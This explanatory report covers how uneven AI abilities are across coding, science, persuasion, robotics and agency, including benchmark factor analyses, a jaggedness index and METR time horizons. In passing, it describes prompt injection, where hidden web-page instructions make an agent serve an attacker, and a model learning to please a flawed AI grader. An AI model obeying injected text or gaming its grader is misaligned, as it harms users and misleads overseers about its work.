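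More recent studies examine what remains once the general factor is removed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. After the general factor, only the second component stood out from what random data would produce, and only slightly. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks but bad at vision and advanced maths, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that this pattern has partly lasted. Most generations of Claude do better on software than their general index implies, but the shortfall in maths had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

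*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
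| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component: about half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |

The shares are not directly comparable. Krakauer's five tests are all written problems with definite answers, whereas Epoch AI's data include video, computer use and games. A narrow set of tests will usually make AI look more uniform. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) apply factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They argue that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial noise, so a difference in rank need not reflect a difference in capability.

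### How a shared trend can mislead

Most of these samples mix older and newer models, and newer models are better at nearly everything. That alone can produce a high correlation between unrelated abilities. In the following invented example, two companies each release a model every year. One company specialises in coding and the other in persuasion.

| Year | Coding specialist: coding | Coding specialist: persuasion | Persuasion specialist: coding | Persuasion specialist: persuasion |
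|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 2024 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 2025 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and persuasion is 0.83, and the first principal component explains 91 percent of the variance. The correlation comes entirely from both abilities improving over time, since in any given year the model that is better at coding is worse at persuasion.

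Now suppose that in 2026 both companies gain another 20 points in coding and none in persuasion. One new model scores 85 in coding and 55 in persuasion, and the other scores 75 and 65. Separate tracks can show persuasion stalling while coding improves. But the correlation across all eight models is 0.82, almost the same as before, so someone who relied on it would miss the change.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. To test for it, Krakauer fitted a straight line through the scores by release date for each of his five tests and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the test. With the trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between tests were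 still positive, with a mean of 0.71. In the invented example, the same procedure would change the correlation from 0.83 to −1. Real models that do better than expected for their release date in one subject tend to do so in the others too.

Years of progress also can't explain the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in their 591 models, because the median model in the larger set they drew from had been on the repository for only 147 days.

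However, differences in model size may explain part of the correlation. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tend to be better across the board, as did Burnell and colleagues. Size can therefore create a correlation between abilities in a sample of models from a single year, much as release dates do in a sample that covers several years. A straight line is also a crude description of progress that has sped up, and Krakauer's sample has only 19 models.

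Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four of the tests, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, by which time models that reason at length before answering had appeared. The idea is plausible, but the second figure is based on only four models, and three components can always reproduce the scores of four models exactly. Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional.

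He also reports that, once the general factor is removed, most of the correlations between the five tests turn negative, with a mean of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because the method would produce a mean of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. All five tests contribute about equally to the first component, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. The exceptions are more informative, because competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests at least two narrower abilities under the general one.

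### Two explanations for the general factor

Even a correlation that survives these corrections doesn't explain why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all.

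In the deep world, a scenario author can extend a single capability level to a domain that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, abilities keep pace only while developers keep investing in each one, and progress in a domain stalls if the money or training data for it runs out.

Epoch AI sees Claude's uneven results as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and the resulting models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training data to be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if skills transferred freely. But it notes that training on such data might still improve performance elsewhere. Reality is probably a mixture, and correlations alone can't establish the proportions.

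### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation compares each score with the average for its own test, so it does not measure how far apart two abilities are. Subtracting 60 points from every robotics score would not change any of the correlations. Under the fixed-gap assumption, all the correlations would be perfect even if coding were always far ahead of robotics. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a very jagged profile and is not evidence for the uniform level.

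The ECI has a related limitation. Every curve in its formula slopes upwards, so a model with a higher capability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is roughly true when AI models are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with people. In the image tests by Rasheed and colleagues, people scored higher than GPT-6 Astra at counting but lower at mathematics, so no single value for people on the index fits both results. An index can rank AI systems fairly well, but human level has no definite place on it.

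Epoch AI calculates separate versions of the index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using changes in the gaps between them to compare how fast the domains have advanced over the long run. The method scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the lines would be roughly parallel even if one domain had advanced twice as fast. The versions can still reveal a sudden jump, or a family of models that is unusually good at maths.

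The largest gap in the evidence is what the benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful tasks. It includes questions about everyday physics and videos, but no tests of persuasion or of controlling a physical robot. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to calculate the cyber version. Epoch AI left out tests that rank models by head-to-head contests instead of giving a score between 0 and 1. It also points out that a highly specialised system may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own domain. One example would be a good robot controller that can't answer exam questions, though it would get a value only if it had taken enough of the benchmarks.

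### Several scales instead of one

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty will fail about half the questions, but the index doesn't indicate which ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to predict success on individual questions using 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people think.

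The method first has a language model rate each question on every scale, using a written rubric that describes what a question at each level requires. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to select small but informative sets of test questions, GPT-4o assigns the ratings, which run from 0 to 5. A question about how quickly a medicine leaves the body might rate 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A question about why a character in a story tells a lie might have the reverse ratings. A model's results on many rated questions then give its ability level on each scale. A model with strong quantitative reasoning and a weak grasp of other minds should pass the first question and fail the second. On a single index, the two questions could look equally hard.

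Zhou and colleagues also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from these ratings whether a system will answer a question correctly. They report that it predicts well for new questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on, whereas average benchmark scores have been a poor guide to single questions. Another advantage of the scales over the ECI is that their rubrics stay the same when new models appear, whereas a benchmark's difficulty on the ECI depends on which models have been tested on it.

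However, the scales describe only what written questions demand, so they cover spatial reasoning but not the dexterity needed to insert a plug. An error in the language model's ratings would carry over into the profile. A scenario author would also need a separate trend for every scale to predict how each ability will grow, which is a different problem from predicting how today's system will do on a new question.

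### Which forecasts an index supports

Forecasting from one index is reasonable for domains that the benchmarks cover. If a new model has an ECI of 160, the formula predicts that it will score about 96 percent on ARC-AGI and 76 percent on WeirdML. Those predictions could be wrong for a model with an unusual speciality, but they will generally be better than a guess based on one other benchmark. The table applies this to the five domains introduced at the start, using the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' list.

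| Domain | Coverage in the index | What one can forecast from it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Several benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified | Scores on similar programming tasks |
| Science | Exam-style questions, such as GPQA Diamond | Answers to hard questions, but not the ability to run a research project |
| Agency | Computer tasks, such as OSWorld and Terminal-Bench | Performance on fairly short, checkable tasks on a computer |
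| Persuasion | None | Nothing without separate evidence |
| Robotics | None | Nothing without separate evidence |

An author who assumes that robots will improve in step with the index would need to support that assumption with measurements of robots over time, because correlations between written tests are not evidence for or against it.

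## How uneven are AI abilities today, from coding to robotics?

Compared with people, AI systems do best on written problems that have definite answers and worst at storing new memories, handling objects and judging which work is worth doing. Researchers need an outside standard to put coding and robotics on one scale, because correlations between benchmarks don't show how far apart these abilities are. They have mostly used human performance as that standard, measuring how well people score on the same test or how long they take to do the same task.

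### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start from test scores. For each task, they subtract the average human score μ from the model's score x and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 then means the same in every domain: the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Next they clip the extremes. With a limit of 3, a z-score of 40 counts as 3, and −5 counts as −3. Without a limit, a single task at which AI is vastly superhuman would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

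J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] / N )

A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse. The worked example uses the maths competition (AIME 2025) and the visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
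| Puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Maths z-score | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzle z-score | 0 | 1 | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank in roughly the top 3 percent of the maths contestants and the bottom 16 percent of people doing the puzzles. Its successor is more capable, and its abilities are less uneven.

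With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores. That gap had to shrink once Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.47 on the puzzles, because maintaining it would have required a z-score of 3.48 in maths, equivalent to 18 correct answers in a 15-question competition. A third task, such as inserting a plug, might have raised the index instead.

The index also doesn't show which abilities are strong and which are weak, and planners need to know this. A system two standard deviations above people at coding and one below them at robotics has an index of 1.5. A system two above at robotics and one below at coding has the same index, but the labour ministry would need opposite plans for it.

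### Ten abilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, examine a wider range of abilities, using ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis of human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult, which would earn a system all 100 points.

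| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something from recent experience and keep it, so it has to relearn the context in every new conversation. It also scores no higher than GPT-4 on memory retrieval and speed. In retrieval, both models produce ideas fluently but get no points for avoiding invented facts. Both score only 3 for speed, even though they write faster than any person, because they earn points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for seven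 other tasks, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. GPT-4 could not do these seven tasks at all, and GPT-5 is slow at handling images and sound.

Abilities are also uneven within the ten categories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-analyses the same scores. In working memory, GPT-5 scores 100 out of 100 for text, 50 for combining different kinds of input, 25 for images and video, and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so falls sharply if any is near zero, is 1.9. Choosing between the two means deciding whether an excellent memory for text can make up for having none for sound. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that their own total has the same problem, since a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired because it remembers nothing. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

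They deliberately left physical skills out of their profile, so it doesn't cover robotics. The 10-point limit also hides any superhuman ability, since a model that does mathematics as well as an educated adult gets the same 10 as one that does it far better. The newer model dates from 2025, so its zero for memory storage may not describe the systems of late 2026.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares several systems on eight dimensions and finds profiles of similar shape at different overall levels. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning actions, working out means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. If rival systems share one shape, a forecaster can infer a good deal about each of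 them from a single score, but not whether that shape will last.

### Level and speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares AI abilities across domains by the length of the tasks that systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method for software. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

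In 2025 METR extended this comparison to other domains by converting results on different benchmarks into task lengths. Hobbs and colleagues list seven of them in a table in their OECD paper, including four already introduced with their projections.

| Domain | Benchmark | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 741 | 2.5 |
| Software engineering | METR's task suite | 137 | 7 |
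| Competition maths | Mock AIME | 119 | 2.9 |
| Driving | Tesla FSD | 93 | 20 |
| Web navigation | WebArena | 2.5 | 5 |
| Computer use | OSWorld | 1.8 | 4 |
| Simulated robotics | RLBench | 1.8 | 6 |

The domains rank differently on level (third column) than on speed of progress (fourth column). The longest horizon is about 410 times the shortest. The software engineering horizon starts one and a half times as long as the driving horizon, but it doubles almost three times as often. After two years at these rates, it would be about seven times as long.

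Computer use and simulated robotics both start at 1/76 of software's level, but both are improving faster. At constant rates, computer use would catch up with software in just under five years. Robotics would take about 22 years, because it doubles every six months, only slightly faster than software, which doubles every seven. A forecaster who knows only that robotics is behind and gaining could be wrong by decades about when it will catch up.

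These figures are approximate. Software has the longest record, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over its full series. The other domains have less data. The 741-minute figure for science questions also warrants caution. Few exam questions take a person twelve hours, so it presumably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the test questions.

Speeds of progress are also hard to compare because the same proportional increase in task length can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. He finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes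 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the 2025 data, computer use was just entering the easier 2-to-30-minute range, whereas software engineering had already passed it. If the same pattern holds outside software, which Fithian's data can't establish, computer use appeared to improve quickly partly because it was entering that range, and its progress will slow down.

### Coding

Coding is the most thoroughly measured ability, but systems have begun to exceed what the tests can measure. METR's tracker has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows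 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

AI progress may have sped up, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast on these tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It calls the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and warns that the underlying index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate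 also doesn't measure whether progress in persuasion or robotics sped up.

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained exercises in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would need less time. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Results vary even among tasks of similar length. On those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

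In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these tests no longer reflect real work. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds much shorter horizons than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The shorter horizons are easy to believe, since METR also finds that messiness lowers performance. The slower growth is less certain, because staff may give harder work to better systems, and the measured success rate would then understate their improvement. Naam also leaves out Anthropic almost entirely, because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

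A scenario could therefore track two kinds of coding separately: well-specified programming, and software engineering that includes finding out what the customer wants. AI is more advanced at the first, but whether it is also improving faster there depends on how one interprets the company data.

### Science and mathematics

The same split between set problems and open-ended work appears in science. AI is very strong on set problems, as the results on formal proofs and FrontierMath show. In all these tests, someone else has chosen the question and the answer can be checked.

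The ability to choose research questions is harder to test, but METR tried to do so in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither test of judgement involved laboratory work, and the results don't show how well AI would choose an experiment in chemistry.

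The right measure of scientific ability also depends on how easily people can check the results. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a correct proof. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 10 percent of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one proof 88 percent of the time, and a proof checker could discard the failures. This model would score poorly on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but it could be very useful to a mathematician. The same method fails for research proposals whose value takes years to establish, because nobody can identify the good ones when they are written.

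A science track based only on competition and exam results would thus describe just the part of a scientist's work in which AI is strongest.

### Persuasion

None of the three scales above measures persuasion. Social ability is the closest thing they measure, and they seem to disagree on it. The OECD rated AI's social interaction 2 out of 5 in late 2024, among its lowest scores, whereas *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* finds social cognition among AI's strongest abilities in 2026. Almost two years of progress may explain part of the difference. The tests also measure different things. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI as lagging at interaction in changing social situations. Social cognition means understanding what other people think and feel, which a system can do without holding a good conversation.

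Persuasion is distinct from the social skills that Hendrycks and colleagues test, which cover understanding other people's beliefs, recognizing emotions in faces, and knowing how people usually behave. A system could pass all of those tests without changing anyone's mind, and failing some of them might not stop a system from being persuasive, because it could still argue fluently and never tire.

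Persuasion has to be tested directly, because scores for social cognition don't measure how persuasive a system is. A direct test needs to compare listeners' beliefs or actions before and after the attempt, and to compare the system with human persuaders. The result depends on who those persuaders are and what counts as success. A system might do better than an untrained volunteer but worse than a professional fundraiser. It might also change the opinions people report after a ten-minute chat without affecting what they do a month later. A scenario that gives persuasion its own track should specify both the human comparison and the measure of success.

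### Robotics

AI's physical abilities are uneven too. In METR's comparison, the time horizon for driving was about 50 times as long as for simulated object manipulation, but it was doubling less than a third as often. A scenario with a single track for physical ability would average driving, a fairly advanced skill that is improving slowly, with object manipulation, which is still primitive but improving faster.

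Driving, the only one of the seven domains that Hobbs and colleagues describe as real-world, shows why the usual standard of 50 percent success doesn't suit every domain. A programmer can use a system that succeeds half the time if automatic tests catch the failures, but a car that completes a 93-minute journey half the time needs a human driver ready to take over. Raising the required success rate shortens the horizon considerably, to only 26 minutes for GPT-5 on software at 80 percent. Comparing domains at 50 percent therefore makes AI look better than it is in those where mistakes are serious.

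GPT-6 Astra's results with rigid objects, cloth and the plug come from real robots, but on prepared tasks. Results from a general-purpose model are also weak evidence of what a specialised robot can do. None of these tests shows a robot working unsupervised in an ordinary home or on a building site, where lighting, clutter and people change from hour to hour. Those settings matter most to the labour ministry because skilled trades consist largely of work in places like these.

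### Agency

A time horizon partly measures agency. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is repairing a complicated program in which every fix reveals a new problem, which requires keeping track of what has failed and changing the plan. However, a long time horizon on software tasks shows agency only in software, the domain METR tested.

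Little of AI's agency in software carried over to computer use in 2025, even on tasks that are simple for people and require no specialist knowledge. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on why long horizons had not yet automated more work, reports that people completed about 73 percent of OSWorld's tasks, typically in under two minutes each, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent. The same generation of AI could do software tasks that took professionals more than an hour. The shortfall on OSWorld was large when METR compared the domains, but it is unlikely to have lasted, because the time horizon for computer use was doubling every four months.

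The 2026 evidence on planning is mixed. The workplace study ranks planning actions among AI's weakest abilities. But GPT-6 Astra, released the month after that study, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all the levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The new model may have largely overcome the weakness, or planning may be easier in a small game, where each action produces an immediate response. Neither the games nor the computer tasks test whether a system can pursue a project for weeks while its client changes the requirements.

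### Is the spread widening or narrowing?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing. Coey believes it is, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. He gives no measurements, and his approach favours his conclusion, because people keep searching for new failures after developers fix the old ones, so the worst known performance will nearly always look bad.

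The ten-part profile only partly supports him. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1. But the average score more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell from 100 percent of the average to 55 percent. In Google's two-task example, the jaggedness index fell even without adjusting for the average.

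The choice of domains alone can reverse the answer. The rows below assume that time horizons in METR's seven domains keep doubling at their 2025 rates for a year. The first row covers all seven domains, and the second leaves out science questions and competition maths.

| Domains included | Longest horizon divided by shortest, at the start | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 412 | about 2,900 |
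| Without science questions and competition maths | 76 | 62 |

If the exam-style domains are included, AI abilities become much more uneven over time, because the leading domain is also improving fastest. Without them, abilities become slightly more even, because robotics gains a little on software. Which selection is better depends on its purpose. The labour ministry has little use for exam questions, but someone forecasting mathematical discovery would want to include them.

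The choice of people for comparison matters as much. Google's maths baseline consists of entrants to a demanding competition. The next table recalculates the index for the same two models, replacing those entrants with two invented groups. The puzzle baseline is unchanged, and clipping is at 3.

| People used as the maths baseline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contestants: average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
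| General public (invented): average 1, standard deviation 1.5 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Elite contestants (invented): average 14, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Compared with the general public, both models are very jagged. Compared with the elite, Gemini 3 Pro is almost perfectly smooth, because it is about half a standard deviation above them in both tasks, even though the models' answers are identical in every row. Because scores are clipped, a model that is already at the limit in maths can improve tenfold without changing its score. Progress in weaker domains then makes it look smoother even while its lead in maths grows.

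How uneven AI abilities look also depends on whether one measures a model alone or together with the software around it. Morris and colleagues compare the model alone with people who have no tools, though they accept that in practice both will have them. METR tests each model together with a program that supplies tools and manages its work. It chooses a program that suits the model after trying a small set of tasks. Added software can make up for a model's weakness, as the human-written grasping movements did for GPT-6 Astra.

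Memory is the hardest case to classify. Developers compensate for missing long-term storage by having the model reread very long texts each time, such as a program's entire code, or by letting it search a database. To a user, the system may then seem to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, these workarounds narrow the gap on short tasks but not on long ones.

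## Why do some abilities advance faster, and will the gaps close?

AI improves fastest where it can make many attempts and get quick, reliable feedback on each. This is possible in coding and mathematics, but mostly not in nursing, negotiation or plumbing. Some of the resulting gaps would close if better software let AI learn from fewer attempts. Others exist because it takes months or years to find out whether an attempt worked.

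The main argument for expecting the unevenness to be brief is that automated AI research will fix AI's remaining weaknesses. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of the code at one leading company. But the available figures don't show that AI research can now accelerate itself, and they cover almost none of the domains where AI lags.

### Attempts and verdicts

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Toner explains that with a good scoring signal, developers can keep running this loop until the model is very good at that kind of problem.

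The loop works poorly without such a signal. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* contrasts chess with law. A program can play millions of chess games and learn immediately who won each one. It could also write millions of legal arguments, but nobody could tell it quickly and accurately which were good. Suppose a computer needs one second to check a piece of code and a lawyer needs half an hour to judge a brief. Checking a million attempts would take the computer less than twelve days and the lawyer 250 working years. A second AI model could grade the arguments, but the first would then learn to write arguments that the second rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong.

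Even clear feedback on an AI's work can also be hard to collect. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why AI agents were good at writing research reports but not at shopping. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points to the consequences of errors. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph in a report, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has already spent the money. He argues that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. This limits the speed of progress because failures take time to occur and few customers want the system to practise on them.

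### Context and opponents

Another advantage of code is that most of what a programmer needs to know is already text. Toner contrasts a code base, which a user can paste straight into a model, with what a colleague needs to know to manage research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague works with several awkward financial portals and guidance documents, some out of date. She has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers an email or a call. Nobody has written most of this down. A system that learned it all for Georgetown would have to start again at another university.

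Models can also lack context that seems too obvious to write down. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and always wins, because he lets it go first and sees its move before choosing his own. When he asked why he was so good at the game, one model's answer was that he must be reading robot minds. By 2025, the answer from a newer model, o3-mini, included the fact that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but was still confused about taking turns. Its training data contains many descriptions of the game, and in nearly all of them both players move at once.

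Opponents also make progress uneven. A research group that uses AI to analyse its data has no opponent trying to disrupt the work. An agent that reads the open web may meet prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to make the agent serve the attacker. Toner adds military uses, where the enemy wants the system to fail. The same model can therefore be dependable in a laboratory but unsafe in customer service.

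In competitive work, the standard for success moves. Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, because success means having an edge over rivals, and the rivals can use the same AI. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a similar example from coding, where one could measure AI by the share of live software issues solved by AI rather than people. But once AI can solve a certain kind of issue, programmers will use it for all issues of that kind, and the remaining issues will be the ones it can't solve. On a measure like this, AI could improve every year and still appear to lag.

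### Why robots trail

Robotics faces several of these problems at once. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, each attempt takes real time, and a failed attempt can break something. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks there is also a deeper reason. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that reasoning tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, while seeing and moving, which people find easy, are hard for machines.

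Erdil starts with how little information people inherit. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, a 250,000th of that. Evolution therefore can only have shaped how the brain is built and how it learns, not specified each connection. It had the most time to improve skills that are old and vital to survival, such as seeing, balancing and grasping, and selection pressure was strongest for them. Language and abstract reasoning are recent by comparison. AI's learning methods are still worse than the brain's in many respects, but AI can compensate by using far more data. By this reasoning, AI should advance early in domains where people have no special inherited talent and data is plentiful, and late in domains like robotics, where people do have such talent and data is scarce.

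The explanation also suggests a way to guess which tasks AI will master first. Where evolution has perfected a skill, nearly everyone is good at it. Almost all adults walk well, but some mathematicians are many times more productive than others. If excellent performers are far better at a task than ordinary ones with the same training, that suggests AI will master it early. On this basis, Erdil expected AI to take on abstract parts of science, software engineering, novels, music and some of the remote work of senior managers before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He doesn't count teaching and pharmacy among the protected jobs, even though they are also done in person, because they require little dexterity.

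Progress in mathematics and coding since then fits this order, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI improves faster where computers can check the answers. Novels would be a better test. Erdil expects AI to be able to write them early because writing is a recent skill with abundant data, whereas a theory based only on automatic checking would predict that this ability comes late.

AI as Normal Technology rejects Moravec's paradox, arguing that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out would make difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look opposed even if they were unrelated. The essay also disputes that reasoning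 is easy for AI, since reasoning outside closed systems like chess requires common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI.

This objection is a strong argument against treating the paradox as a general law, but the practical obstacles to training robots remain. The essay's historical example matters more to the labour ministry. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s but needed suitable chips to work. A similar jump in robotics would surprise a ministry that assumed progress would stay slow.

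In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) considers extrapolating trends fairly reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, but unreliable for tasks that it can't do at all. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text, which were AI's most prominent abilities nine years later. The fixed-gap assumption is therefore weakest for domains where AI can do almost nothing yet.

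Erdil also offers a rough estimate of when AI might match the brain's learning methods, which would close many gaps at once. Developers already have as much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person uses in growing up, so they lack only the right algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding it will take between about 10³⁰ operations, an upper estimate of what developers have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have computed. He treats each of the fifteen factors of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the fifteen, which gives them a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the chance should be significantly above 10 percent because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The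 result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, for which he has no direct evidence.

### The argument that automated research closes the gaps

According to the convergence argument, the gaps can start to close once AI is good at one job, AI research, even if it is still weak at others. That job suits AI unusually well because the material is code, the experiments run on computers, and many results come with a score. AI companies also have a strong motive to pursue it. Cotra expects that the gaps may close all at once rather than gradually, because the companies see a truly general system as the main goal and put only as much effort into products as investors require. A company about to automate its own research would have little reason to spend years training today's models for other jobs, such as wedding planning.

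AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, sets out the steps in order. The table adds the premise each step depends on.

| Step | What AI can do | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | Skill at checkable programming carries over to a company's messy engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of AI research, including the choice of experiments | AI can learn research judgement, or needs little of it |
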